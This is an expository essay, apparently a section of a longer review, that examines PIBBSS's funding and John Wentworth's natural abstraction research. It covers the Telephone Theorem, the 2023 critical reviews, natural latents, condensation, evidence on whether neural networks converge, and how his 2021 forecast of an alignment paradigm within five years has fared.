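In 2024 PIBBSS asked donors for $3 million, enough for 18 months with about seven technical staff and a 20-person fellowship. Its minimum budget was $1.2 million for a year. It estimated that a fellow cost about $30,000 for three months and an affiliate $50,000 for six. Gavin Leech, who had volunteered on its admissions team, commented on the appeal that PIBBSS usually had less than a year's funding while pursuing a strategy that needs much longer to produce results.

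Open Philanthropy recommended $239,000 for the fellowship in 2023. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) records three grants in April 2025 totaling $1,686,290, about seven times as much. The grants were meant to fund a summer fellowship for academics, as part of a program to increase the number of people working on catastrophic risks. The money was thus at least partly for bringing people into the field, which a cohort can do even if its research produces no useful results.

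The organisation has since renamed itself Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt) and kept PIBBSS as the name of the fellowship. *Three opportunities from Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS) with upcoming deadlines* advertised a London fellowship for summer 2026, at $4,000 a month plus help with housing. It also advertised two-year postdoctoral positions on mathematical foundations for interpretability at the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto. According to *PrincInt PIBBSS opportunities*, the postdocs' subjects included the geometry of learning and the renormalization group, a method physicists use to find which details of a system still matter at larger scales. PrincInt was also a partner in a fellowship that summer for mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists, described in *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship*.

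Kidd was therefore partly right about the direction, although this interpretability work is more theoretical than the kind he had in mind. The two-year positions also suit the work better than a summer does, since two years is within the time he thought a connector needs.

The fellowship still recruits from a wide range of fields. PrincInt's first winter cohort is due to start in Cape Town in November 2026 and run until February 2027. Many of the first fellows came from physics and philosophy, but *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship* also invites people from linguistics, media studies and the wider humanities. Applicants don't need a project of their own, because the organisers help them develop one with a mentor during the interviews.

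## 2023 to 2026: the mathematics of natural abstraction is reviewed and revised

John Wentworth's plan depended on AI systems forming concepts that people can recognise. His "thermometer of abstraction" could find trees inside a trained network only if the network had something like the human concept of a tree. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that it usually will, because the world has high-level concepts on which many different minds converge. Wentworth backed the hypothesis with theorems that critics could check, and in 2023 they published detailed reviews of it.

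### What the hypothesis claims

An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most of the detail. Engineers can predict what a computer will do by tracking voltages on its chips without following the electrons, and for most purposes they can ignore the exact voltages too and treat the chip as a logic circuit. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving. The motion of each of the cat's hairs has no effect that the mouse could predict, so the mouse, or any other animal in its position, can ignore it.

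In a set of slides, Wentworth described abstraction as summarising whatever information from one chunk of the world is relevant far away from it. He thought that such summaries are usually tiny compared with the chunk, that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of cognitive architectures converge on roughly the same ones. Any of these claims could be false while the others hold. For example, small summaries might exist, but different minds might use different ones.

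*Convergence of abstractions*, by the research group Dovetail, explains why convergence would help with alignment. People value things like friendship and the absence of pain, not arrangements of particles, so an AI meant to pursue human values probably needs the same concepts in a precise enough form. Researchers who look inside a trained network also have to translate what they find into concepts they understand. Both tasks become easier if the environment largely determines which concepts a mind forms. Developers might then find the AI's representation of human values and make it the target of a fairly simple optimiser, though Dovetail calls this far from a sufficient plan. If the hypothesis is false, researchers may need to put more effort into making AI systems use human concepts.

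### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's best-known early result, *The Telephone Theorem*, concerns information that travels a long way. It compares the world to the game in which people whisper a message down a line and the errors pile up. In his physical example, heat from a toaster reaches a distant instrument through successive layers of air, each affecting the next.

Call the source *M*₀ and the layers *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on, where each layer depends on the earlier ones only through the layer just before it. This is a Markov chain. The mutual information *I*(*M*₀; *M*ₙ) is the number of bits by which knowing layer *n* reduces uncertainty about the source. No layer can know more about the source than the layer that informed it, so

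*I*(*M*₀; *M*₁) ≥ *I*(*M*₀; *M*₂) ≥ *I*(*M*₀; *M*₃) ≥ … ≥ 0.

The amount of information each layer carries about the source never rises along the chain and can't go below zero, so it approaches a limit. Far along the chain, neighbouring layers therefore carry almost exactly the same amount. In *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, Leon Lang showed that two neighbouring layers carry equal information only if any two values that can occur together imply the same probabilities for the source. If *f*ₙ(*M*ₙ) stands for those probabilities, *P*(*M*₀ | *M*ₙ), then in the limit *f* has the same value at one layer as at the next. It is therefore a conserved quantity, and it contains all the surviving information about the source.

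Suppose the message is two fair coin flips. Each person passes on the first flip perfectly but gets the second wrong 10% of the time. The first listener has about 1.53 bits of information about the original message, and the tenth has about 1.01 bits. The amount approaches one bit as the line gets longer, because only the first flip, which everybody copies exactly, survives.

One reader gave what he called an uncharitable summary of the theorem: half of it is a tautology, and the other half is the observation that nobody can keep losing information forever. This is close to fair as a description of the mathematics. The theorem is still a useful hint to look for abstractions among conserved quantities, such as the energy of a gas in a sealed box. But it doesn't show that the conserved quantity is small enough to count as a summary, and it describes only the limit of infinite distance, where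 most of the abstractions people use are lost. The speed of a turning gear, for example, matters to somebody a few feet away, but that detail is lost in another galaxy.

### Nine claims under review

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of Wentworth's work in 2023, after checking their understanding with him in person and showing him a draft. They found that his informal style made it easy to confuse conjectures, proven results and intuitions. To separate them, they divided the natural abstraction hypothesis into a background claim, four claims about which concepts minds learn, and four about how to define those concepts mathematically.

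The mathematical claims rely on redundancy. A gear encodes its speed many times over, so any small patch of it is enough to estimate that speed, though not the velocity of a single distant atom. Wentworth proposed that natural abstractions depend only on redundant information.

| Claim | Support in early 2023 |
|---|---|
| The world allows good, small summaries | Many everyday examples, but no theorem showing that the summaries are small |
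| Most minds draw on the same limited stock of abstractions | Mixed evidence from neural networks; no theorem |
| The abstractions in this stock are distinct and don't blend into one another | Examples; no theorem |
| Any general mind can learn the whole stock | The speed at which people learn a new concept such as snow |
| Humans and machine learning models both use it | Individual cases, such as human chess concepts in the program AlphaZero |
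| Natural abstractions depend only on redundant information | Informal arguments that other plausible definitions give the same result |
| Two proposed definitions capture redundancy | Proof sketches; Wentworth was less sure of this than of most other claims |
| Most information is not redundant | Informal physical argument |
| Distance, noise and chaos are the reason | Informal physical argument |

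The reviewers wrote full proofs of two results that Wentworth had sketched about a year and a half earlier: the Telephone Theorem and a generalisation of the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem from statistics. For the second, suppose a few numbers can summarise everything that a large set of loosely connected variables reveals about some unknown parameters. Then all but a few of the variables must follow distributions from a well-behaved class called exponential families. Wentworth had hoped to prove that abstractions lead to distributions of this kind. He told the reviewers that his proof was wrong, and that he now thought there was an 80% chance that the claim was false.

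The theorems that survived supported few of the nine claims. The reviewers agreed that examples and intuition gave substantial evidence for many of the claims, but they warned readers against treating the mathematics as further evidence. They also disputed Wentworth's remark that the core theory was 80% finished, because it had four gaps.

One was that his results concerned how much information two minds share, not how the minds encode it. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If one mind stores a fact and another stores a version scrambled by such a function, information theory treats the two versions as equivalent, although neither mind could use the other's. A result about alignment needs concepts that people can translate in practice.

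The definitions also depended on how one divides a system into variables. The reviewers imagined two particles that are always on the same side of a line. Each particle's position reveals which side the other is on, so a description that lists their positions contains redundant information. Physicists could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and in the reviewers' example that description contains no redundant information. Nobody had a theory of which description was right.

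Third, the results held only in infinite limits. Finally, no theorem showed that the summaries are small, although Wentworth had called this "basically proven".

The reviewers worried most about the lack of experiments. Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim and had developed the theory to test it, but after more than three years nobody had run a major test. Other researchers were already comparing the features that different neural networks learn, without his theory. Wentworth had often said that somebody else could tidy up his proofs. The reviewers replied that hardly anybody does this unprompted, and that they themselves were the first to write up even the main theorems.

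### Soares tries to follow the proofs

The same year, Nate Soares, who had written MIRI's case for deconfusion in 2018, published his own review. He and Wentworth had arranged to take a cross-country flight together, which airline mishaps stretched to about 36 hours. Soares questioned him throughout the trip and then continued online. He wanted the project to succeed because he had worked on the same idea at MIRI some years earlier.

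Soares explained the appeal of natural abstraction with the example of a box of gas. Suppose somebody wants to know the velocity of particle number 57 after a long time. With near-perfect knowledge of the starting conditions and enormous computing power, they could simulate every collision. Anyone with less, even a superintelligence, can do no better than a standard formula that depends on the average energy, so they have to use the concept of energy or something equivalent. Soares hoped that concepts like "tree" and "window" were like this too, although they are messier.

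Soares could not find this in the mathematics. One of Wentworth's theorems starts with an infinite set of variables, repeatedly redraws one of them given all the others, and keeps whatever information never changes. According to the theorem, given this information, variables far along any non-repeating sequence provide no further information about a finite summary of the system. Soares constructed an example in which the infinite case did not match the limit of the finite ones. The theorem might be true, but it did not apply to windows, because there are only finitely many of them. He wrote that physicists often use equations that work well in finite cases and ignore mathematicians who complain about infinity, and that Wentworth had done the opposite.

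He similarly criticised the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem for assuming that a small summary exists, rather than explaining why such summaries exist so often. Wentworth conceded that he had kept confusing the information that needs summarising with the summary itself, and that this left a big gap in the theorems.

Another dispute ended faster because Wentworth's claim was specific enough for Soares to reduce it to a small example, a kind of check that doesn't require a field to have a paradigm. Wentworth had argued that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, because a market will pass up a guaranteed gain. Suppose a stranger offers a deal that costs Alice $1 and gives Bob $3, and Alice refuses. The stranger then offers the reverse, and Bob refuses. Each would have gained $2 if they had accepted both deals. Soares replied that two sufficiently capable traders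 would accept both deals and even out the gains between themselves, or sign a contract before they knew who would benefit. Wentworth seems to have changed his mind during the conversation.

Soares concluded that Wentworth had good intuitions and was asking worthwhile questions, but kept treating suggestive results as if they supported much broader claims. He asked Wentworth to be more careful, saying he wanted to protect the trust that lets researchers take one another's descriptions of a theorem at face value. Soares could identify the exact step where Wentworth's argument broke down because Wentworth had published it. MIRI's own work after 2018 had given outsiders no chance to hold it to the same standard.

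### Wentworth's replies

Wentworth answered Chan, Lang and Jenner point by point and accepted much of what they said. He agreed that his results ignored encoding, which he had been working on for the past month, and that abstractions belong to finite systems. He withdrew his claim to have nearly proved that summaries are small. He wrote that he had been "a bit overexcited" and had relied on intuitions from physics that might not hold in general.

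Wentworth resisted the objection about variables. He thought that because physics acts locally, there is a strongly preferred way to divide up the world, and no reasonable description would mix together five distant patches of space. One reviewer was unconvinced, because physicists constantly use the centre of mass, which also combines particles that may be far apart. A physicist who studies how the classical world emerges from quantum mechanics had met the same difficulty in his own field. He and several colleagues use location in space to choose their variables, and he called this about as basic a constraint as physics offers. His comment supports Wentworth, but it concerns particles, and nobody has explained how to apply the idea to find the right variables for a language model.

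Wentworth mentioned some relatively simple experiments he had run the previous summer on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. He said he ran experiments when he could learn something about the right answer from them, and was not trying to build an impressive, defensible case. He also preferred to sketch an argument until he knew the right way to formalise it, because academic incentives push people to add whatever assumptions make a proof go through, even if those assumptions don't match reality.

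This is a sensible warning about premature rigour, but the finite case shows the drawback of delaying rigour. Wentworth later admitted that this case had been harder than he expected when he wrote the posts under review. Writing out his arguments in full had led the reviewers to predict that most of the work would be in the finite case.

Wentworth was less open to outside judgment about why abstraction matters. The reviewers doubted that a theory of agents has to begin with a theory of abstraction. He answered that people would see the need only after repeatedly trying and failing to solve the problems of agent foundations themselves. He may be right, but grantmakers and researchers from other fields can't check this kind of reason, just as they couldn't check MIRI's intuitions in 2018.

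In a later retrospective, one of the reviewers stood by the criticisms. He regretted not making it clearer that Wentworth's writing was much more optimistic than his own view. He also had the impression that people now discussed natural abstraction much less. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, estimates that one to ten people work on the topic full-time.

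### Natural latents

Wentworth continued with David Lorell, and their main answer to the critics is *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), funded by the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In it, they consider two observers, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain what they see in completely different ways. Each observer uses *latent variables*, quantities that appear in a model but that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a die. They ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent variables, whatever they are, contain hers.

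A *natural latent*, written Λ, has to meet two conditions.

- **Mediation.** Once somebody knows Λ, *X*₁ tells them nothing more about *X*₂. In symbols, *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) *P*(*X*₂ | Λ). In the approximate version, the two parts may still share up to ε bits: *I*(*X*₁; *X*₂ | Λ) ≤ ε.
- **Redundancy.** Each part alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, *H*(Λ | *X*₁) = *H*(Λ | *X*₂) = 0, where *H* is entropy, the uncertainty that remains, measured in bits. In the approximate version, each of these entropies may be as large as ε.

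Temperature is the standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, two well-separated chunks give almost the same reading, so either one is enough to determine the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the detailed motion in one chunk provides practically no information about the motion in the other.

Three coin flips are enough to show both conditions at work. Call the flips *S*, *N*₁ and *N*₂. Alice and Bob observe *X*₁ = (*S*, *N*₁) and *X*₂ = (*S*, *N*₂). The two parts share *S*, and each has its own noise.

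| Candidate for Λ | Uncertainty left after seeing *X*₁ | Uncertainty left after seeing *X*₂ | Bits still shared once Λ is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (*S*, *N*₁) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*S* meets both conditions exactly. The pair (*S*, *N*₁) also satisfies mediation, but it fails redundancy by one bit because *X*₂ does not reveal the coin *N*₁. A constant satisfies redundancy because it can be computed from either part, but it fails mediation by one bit because it does not explain the shared flip. Λ must therefore be large enough to satisfy mediation and small enough to satisfy redundancy.

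The main theorem concerns any variable Λ that satisfies mediation and any variable Λ′ that satisfies redundancy. It states that Λ determines Λ′. The exact case has a short proof. Somebody can calculate Λ′ from *X*₁ alone, and somebody else can calculate it from *X*₂ alone. Given Λ, the two parts are independent, so the two calculations must be independent as well. But they always give the same answer, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is fixed. Once Λ is known, then, Λ′ has no freedom left. In the approximate case, the remaining uncertainty obeys

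*H*(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε(mediation) + 2ε(redundancy).

If Alice uses a natural latent, and Bob's latents fully account for what *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common, Bob's latents must contain Alice's. If both use natural latents, each can calculate the other's, so the two concepts differ only in their labels.

The redundancy condition is also necessary for this guarantee. Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent variable, since *X*₁ trivially explains whatever it shares with *X*₂, or he could use *X*₂. Alice's concept must be a function of Bob's in both cases, so it must be a function of *X*₁ alone and also of *X*₂ alone, as the redundancy condition requires.

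The authors suggest that scientists could use the theorem to protect their work against a change of paradigm. If the old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly and a new theory explains how they are connected, any natural latent of the old theory will reappear in the new one. This would give a field whose researchers think it has no paradigm yet a way to recognise concepts worth keeping before one arrives. But this depends on the theorem's assumptions. One critic of convergence arguments pointed out that even the textbook case, deriving thermodynamics from the motion of particles, involves choosing how coarsely to group the states and making an extra assumption about the early universe. In such cases, the old and new theories may not agree on the parts to which the theorem should apply.

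### How much the theorem repairs

The paper addresses the 2023 objections about infinity and precision. It needs only two observations, states its assumptions, proves its theorems, and gives an error bound for cases where the conditions hold only approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results usually agree, so each batch nearly determines the other's result, with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty left over. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the first result to within about 0.12 bits. In principle, Soares could now have his theorem about finitely many windows, but the bound gets worse as the number of separate observations grows, so the authors advise grouping them into a few large chunks.

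The theorem doesn't show that natural latents are common or small. An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be determined with certainty from either *X*₁ or *X*₂ alone, and *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given that quantity. Suppose *X*₁ is a coin flip and *X*₂ is a report of it that is wrong 10% of the time. A constant leaves 0.53 bits of shared information unexplained, and the flip itself remains uncertain by 0.47 bits given only the report, so neither is close to a natural latent. The authors acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist, even approximately, and give physical examples where they would expect one. How often the world resembles the gas rather than the unreliable report is still an empirical question, as it was in 2023.

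The authors assume that Alice and Bob can agree on some way to split their observations, which leaves open the problem of choosing variables. In the three-coin example, the result depends heavily on the split. Together, *X*₁ and *X*₂ contain the flips *S*, *N*₁ and *N*₂. Another observer could record the same flips with *S* in one part and both noise flips in the other. Those parts are independent, so the only natural latent between them is a constant, and the concept *S* disappears even though no information is lost.

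For ordinary concepts, the assumption is nearly circular. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an earlier introduction to the idea, describes the general properties of dogs as a natural latent between individual dogs. But someone has to pick out the dogs before looking for what they share. A commenter on that introduction contrasted this with thermodynamics, which began with the observation that heat moves things and arrived at its concepts afterward. Soares had raised the same worry about windows.

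Encoding is still a problem too. In the coin example, replace *S* with a long string of random bits, and let Bob store it scrambled by a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. Bob's version still meets both conditions perfectly. The theorem still holds, so his concept determines Alice's, but the translation could take longer than the age of the universe. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes the practical goal as mapping faithfully between the internal variables of two minds, which requires a translation that somebody can carry out. It also calls the conditions "a fairly low-level tool", which seems about right.

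The reviewers had also asked for more engagement with earlier research. The 2025 paper has five references, none of them to the information theory literature on what two variables have in common. In 1973, Peter Gács and János Körner studied the largest quantity that two people can each calculate from their own variable. Exact natural latents exist when that quantity accounts for all the information the variables share, but Gács and Körner found that it usually falls far short. Wentworth and Lorell add the argument about translation between observers, but they do not say in the paper which parts of their mathematics are new.

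The paper contains no experiments. Its only calculation, about the coin, illustrates the bound but could not have provided evidence against the hypothesis.

### Condensation

In 2025, Sam Eisenstat approached the same goal from another direction with a theory called *condensation*, which starts from the effort of looking things up. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation*, compares it with Claude Shannon's theory of information. Shannon asked how to encode a set of facts for somebody who will need all of them, while Eisenstat asked how to arrange the facts for somebody who may need only some of them at a time. In *Condensation and Relevance*, Demski compared ordinary compression to mashing everything together, whereas condensation also saves space but sorts the information into separate droplets, so that a typical question requires only a few.

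The three coins can be thought of as stored in books, where a reader must read every book relevant to the question in full. Describing *X*₁ takes at least two bits, describing *X*₂ takes two, and describing both takes three.

| Arrangement | Cost of *X*₁ | Cost of *X*₂ | Cost of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One book with all three flips | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One book for *X*₁ and another for *X*₂ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
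| Separate books for *S*, *N*₁ and *N*₂ | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Only the last arrangement reaches the minimum in every column, by putting the shared flip in its own book. It recovers the same concept as the natural latent and also has a place for the noise. *A Summary of Condensation* explains that when the quantities being minimized are all low, each source of noise must attach only to the observations it influences. This works well when one or a few observations are enough to estimate the relevant hidden quantity, a requirement very close to the redundancy condition.

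Natural latents concern what a chosen set of parts has in common. Condensation extends this by handling many observations at once, with concepts that belong to different groups of observations. Eisenstat also proved a result he called an objectivity theorem, which *Elementary Condensation* roughly summarizes as saying that any two agents who carve up the data well enough will agree on what its concepts are. Wentworth and Eisenstat reached similar conclusions from different definitions, which gives some reason to think that the conclusions don't depend on one researcher's choices. Their agreement is weaker evidence than an experiment would be, because both were already convinced that good models share their concepts and looked for mathematics to express that.

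The theory also starts from a given list of observations, so it doesn't answer the 2023 objection about variables. Its exact version describes ideal cases. *Research Directions in Condensation* reports current work on almost perfect condensation and on a version based on the length of computer programs instead of probabilities.

That second version has trouble with a long random string in which 70% of the digits are ones. A good condensation should use one book for the 70% figure and another small book for each digit. Each digit contains only about 0.88 bits of information, but *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* points out that a separate string can't be shorter than one bit. The total is therefore much longer than the best compression, and the theory will either drop the 70% figure or group the digits awkwardly. Eisenstat apparently has a repair, in which the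 top book supplies probabilities for the others, but he may not have finished it. The flaw is a good sign in one respect, because the theory was definite enough for somebody to find a small case where it gives the wrong answer.

### Do neural networks converge?

None of these theorems can show that real minds use natural latents, and most of the evidence on that comes from researchers outside Wentworth's program. In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner found this evidence mixed. Image-recognition networks often learn similar features and learn to classify examples in a similar order. Language models of different sizes develop, in much the same way, parts that continue a repeated pattern. But Li and colleagues found in 2015 that some features appear in one network and not in another trained for the same task. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) reported that separate training runs of the language model BERT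 generalise differently to new tasks. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on problems from group theory, a branch of algebra, and found that they learned different representations even with the same architecture and order of training data.

The group theory result is a problem for a strong version of the hypothesis, because those networks had almost everything in common. It may matter less for ordinary concepts, because an algebra problem can have several equally good solutions, while under the hypothesis the physical world favours some summaries over others.

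In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the idea that capable networks are converging on a shared model of reality. They compared networks by which items each one treats as similar, and reported that vision models and language models agree more as they become larger. Wentworth and Lorell cite the paper as evidence that modern networks largely converge. They also point out that engineers can sometimes merge two trained networks, and that researchers find recognisable human concepts inside networks. They add that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which suggests that babies have already picked out most of the things a word might mean.

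Robert Adragna, a Dovetail fellow in the winter of 2025 to 2026, doubted that the connection was so direct. His research questions included whether the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is evidence for natural abstraction and whether anybody could build a dataset that represents the world without bias. The second question matters to the first because language models learn from text that people wrote, and vision models learn largely from pictures that people chose to take. Networks trained on this material could agree because they all copied human concepts, even if a mind that learned about the world in some other way would form different ones. With today's training methods, that kind of agreement might be good enough for alignment, but it would not support the claim that the world itself determines the concepts. Two networks may also agree that cats resemble dogs without sharing a precise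 concept of either.

The belief-state experiments by Adam Shai's group avoid part of this problem. The group designed the processes that generated the training data, so the data contained no human concepts. It found the predicted geometry first in transformers and later in recurrent networks. This is probably the cleanest evidence that different architectures can converge on the same internal structure. But the processes had only a few hidden states, and the theory behind the prediction came from physics, not from natural latents.

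People also disagree about what would count as evidence against the hypothesis. It is usually stated as a claim about "most" or "a wide variety of" cognitive systems. One reader of the 2023 review complained that whenever he found two systems that didn't share a concept, a supporter could reply that the claim was only about most systems. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth's introduction to the project, pointed out that humans have nearly identical brains but divide up colours differently, and that some ancient cultures had no zero. A defender can answer that people learn zero quickly once shown it. *Abstractions are not Natural*, which grew out of conversations at an agent foundations fellowship, disputes the convergence claim as a whole. In a related discussion, a sceptic asked what would count as strong evidence against the hypothesis if existing systems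 that don't share abstractions do not count.

In a better test, researchers would name the kinds of system beforehand, identify the natural latents in some data, and predict which variables each system should learn. The hypothesis would fail if the systems predicted well using other variables. In early 2026, Adragna was still asking what an empirical test would require.

### Too many natural latents

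Adragna also raised a problem that would make such a test difficult even if everyone agreed on the definitions. Suppose the dogs in a collection share a natural latent, "dog". Those with three legs and grey fur share another natural latent, which contains everything in "dog" plus those two properties. The same is true of any other group with something extra in common. Twenty dogs form more than a million possible groups, and no AI could learn a concept for every one. The theory therefore needs a rule for which natural latents a mind will learn.

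This doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorem, because all natural latents for two fixed parts of the world are equivalent. The number grows because there are so many ways to choose the parts, so the objection is a new form of the 2023 problem of variables. Soares had expected something similar, guessing that once the definition was loose enough to include windows, there would be many natural abstractions, and that the ones a mind noticed would depend heavily on its architecture, training and goals.

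Defenders of natural latents have answered a similar worry by arguing that latents covering more of space and time are more likely to be relevant to any given mind, unless that mind has a special reason to care about a local one. For example, the features that all cats share are spread over millions of animals, whereas the genome of one particular cat matters only near that cat. This is plausible as a rough guide, and researchers could test it by checking whether networks learn widespread latents first.

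The critic in that exchange asked what cats look like to a mouse. A mouse has to avoid the cat every time, including the first, and the features that cats share worldwide may not be the ones that matter most for this. The defenders had already allowed for exceptions of this kind, such as a mind that keeps meeting the same cat. But each exception depends on the needs of a particular mind, and the more exceptions the theory requires, the less the environment alone determines which concepts a mind will have. Adragna's list of open questions includes how natural abstractions can be universal and still depend on an observer's goals.

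## The forecast of a paradigm within five years, checked against the record

Wentworth expected his work on natural abstraction to help give alignment a paradigm. In *The Plan*, posted on 10 December 2021, he predicted that within about five years the field would go from a "basically-preparadigmatic" state to a "basically-paradigmatic" one, meaning one with a general roadmap and a set of tools. The five years end in December 2026.

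He also made a weaker forecast: he expected at least to have a workable paradigm himself, whether or not anybody else adopted it. Kuhn defined a paradigm as something a community shares, so this would be closer to a research agenda that has started to work than to a paradigm.

Wentworth called the field's change of state a crucial part of the reasoning behind his better than even odds for the whole plan. The date itself came from looking at the rate of progress, plus a "gut feel" for how close the field's frames were to what it needed. He would change strategy only once artificial general intelligence (AGI) seemed 18 to 24 months away. (He actually guessed that his fallback solution would take under a year to put together, and the rest was a safety margin.)

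He attached no probability to the five-year date. But he did describe several things that should happen on the way:

- **Algorithms.** He hoped to have efficient methods for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022.
- **Use in interpretability.** Engineers would then apply the algorithms to neural networks while he worked on other problems.
- **A measuring instrument.** His "thermometer of abstraction" would give numerical answers to questions such as whether a network knows what a tree is, or has a notion of human values.
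- **Selection theorems.** These are proofs about what evolution and gradient descent tend to produce, for example why organisms and trained networks are so modular. He wanted experiments to confirm them.

Only the algorithms had their own date. The instrument and the theorems were alternative routes to a paradigm, and he said there were others, so the forecast could still come true if one failed. He didn't expect other people to find either the instrument or the theorems a plausible route yet.

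### One year in

In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), Wentworth thought the plan was going "pretty well". He disclosed that he had privately expected it to take about eight years, three for the core concepts and five for crossing the theory-practice gap, with some overlap. He judged that progress had matched or slightly beaten that estimate, which left seven years, and he was a little more optimistic than before.

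The only milestone with a date was missed. Wentworth wrote that the efficient algorithms "basically didn't happen". He and a colleague had also tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, which basically did not work either. A second experiment, on a small image-generating network, had gone quite well, but he had written up neither. Much of his year had gone to conferences, workshops and training newcomers at MATS. Theory had moved faster than he expected and practice more slowly. He described this as a possible sign that the theory was losing touch with reality, but considered the discrepancy too small to worry about yet.

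He deserves credit for naming the warning sign himself. But his optimism rose in a year when the only mark due had failed, so the marks influenced him less than his own sense of how the theory was going. That sense was not very reliable. He reported a satisfying proof that natural abstractions take a certain mathematical form, the "maxent form", and his next step was to implement the algorithms it implied. This seems to be the result about exponential families that he soon told his reviewers he had got wrong.

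Wentworth also thought that the general shape of the coming paradigm had become visible. He wrote that by early 2022 he, Scott Garrabrant and fellow alignment theorist Paul Christiano were all working on roughly the same problem, which was how to identify the concepts inside a mind. Interpretability researchers were approaching it through experiments. He gave a 40% chance that within one to two years the field would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks. A reader asked which of Garrabrant's work he meant, since the titles of Garrabrant's recent posts didn't suggest it. Wentworth answered that Garrabrant hadn't published much on it yet and that the two had talked about it in person, but not recently. Readers therefore had little published work with which to check the claim about Garrabrant.

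Wentworth's long-term target was still an AI that pursues human values, but he now thought a different target might work better for an early superhuman AI. It could be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it, do what its operators mean, or imitate people. The choice would depend on which of these goals an AI's own concepts can express. His daily work stayed the same, because he thought every option required an understanding of abstraction.

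A reader doubted that natural concepts would be precise enough for any of these goals. An AI might have a good concept of a tree, yet its behavior in some important case might depend on whether a palm counts as one. Wentworth replied that natural abstractions are clusters of similar things, which don't need sharp definitions. The reader answered that the edges of a cluster would still shift with the training data, and that misalignment was most likely to arise there.

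### The instrument comes to depend on a theorem

A year later, in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth named natural latents as the clearest progress since the last update. The thermometer had acquired a new name, the "pragmascope", and a procedure in three steps:

1. Train a neural network on the environment in question.
2. Find the structures inside it that correspond to natural abstractions.
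3. Translate them into a standard form that people can read.

The second step requires a theorem that specifies which structures researchers should look for. Wentworth called it the "grand theorem" and hoped it would show that certain structures in any evolved or trained system come to match the natural abstractions around that system. In 2021 he had presented the thermometer as an engineering goal that would keep the theory grounded. Now he needed the theory before he could build the thermometer, and he gave no date for either.

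Wentworth had also stopped treating selection theorems as his own next project. His best guess was that singular learning theory had the right conceptual picture and that the people developing it were heading in the right direction, though he was not yet convinced by some of its measures. Leaving the work to them was sensible, but the theory developed independently of him, so its successes are weak evidence of how well he had judged his own pace.

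Wentworth and Lorell checked their ideas mostly by talking through test cases. They imagined, for example, a solid object simulated as connected particles, then as a grid of cells that light up wherever the object is, and asked how their mathematics would apply to each. If an idea survived, they coded a small model. The coding took days, but working out what to try next took much longer. For the previous couple of months they had also been experimenting with an image generator. If that went well, they planned to turn it into a simple product and see how it did on the market.

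### The image editor

The product was to be an image editor. Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months in late 2023 and early 2024 trying to find natural latents inside a standard image-generating network and edit them. If natural latents match human concepts, changing one should feel like changing a thing in the picture. At each step they tried the easiest and crudest method, hoping that it would be enough or that its failure would teach them something. At the end of 2024 Wentworth reported that it had not worked very well, that they had learned little, and that the project had been "a pretty major mistake".

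Customers would have been good judges, since they don't care whether a theory is elegant. But the editor does not seem to have got far enough for outsiders to judge it. The editor's failure is also hard to interpret, because a crude method can fail even if the theory behind it is correct.

A reader asked how this result compared with the image experiment that had gone "quite well" in 2022. Wentworth said it was about as successful, but that he and Lorell had set a much higher standard this time. They wanted to move one person's head, while in the earlier experiment it had been enough to move anything in a natural way. Roughly the same performance had therefore counted as a success in one update and a failure in another. Readers could not have known this, because he had published neither the earlier result nor the standard he used to judge it.

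He and Lorell also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics. A simulator based on the theory should be able to choose automatically which details to leave out, a choice people now make by hand. The work had produced nothing notable by the end of the year.

By then Wentworth had largely given up hope that the field would soon become paradigmatic. Much of his optimism had rested on that hope, and he now put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. He and Lorell would have to do more of the work themselves, and they estimated that they needed to become three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. Wentworth thought this was possible, since he estimated that working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive. He also thought the two of them had achieved far more than he would have expected in 2020.

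The reader who had asked about the earlier experiment also reminded Wentworth of his 2022 warning about theory losing touch with reality. Wentworth answered that crossing the theory-practice gap had been about as hard as he expected. He worried more about the opposite danger, that findings about current networks would not matter for future ones. This worry is reasonable, but it gives less weight to experiments on current networks, which were the ones most likely to show that he was wrong.

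Wentworth also disagreed with much of the interpretability field about what to study. He called its focus on language models a mistake and wanted researchers to concentrate on image networks, because pixels are closer to the physical world than words are. Commenters pointed out that text is cleaner and already divides the world into useful concepts. Wentworth replied that this division was one of the main things researchers needed to understand. In 2022 he had expected the field to adopt his framing of the problem fairly quickly, but two years later he was still arguing for it.

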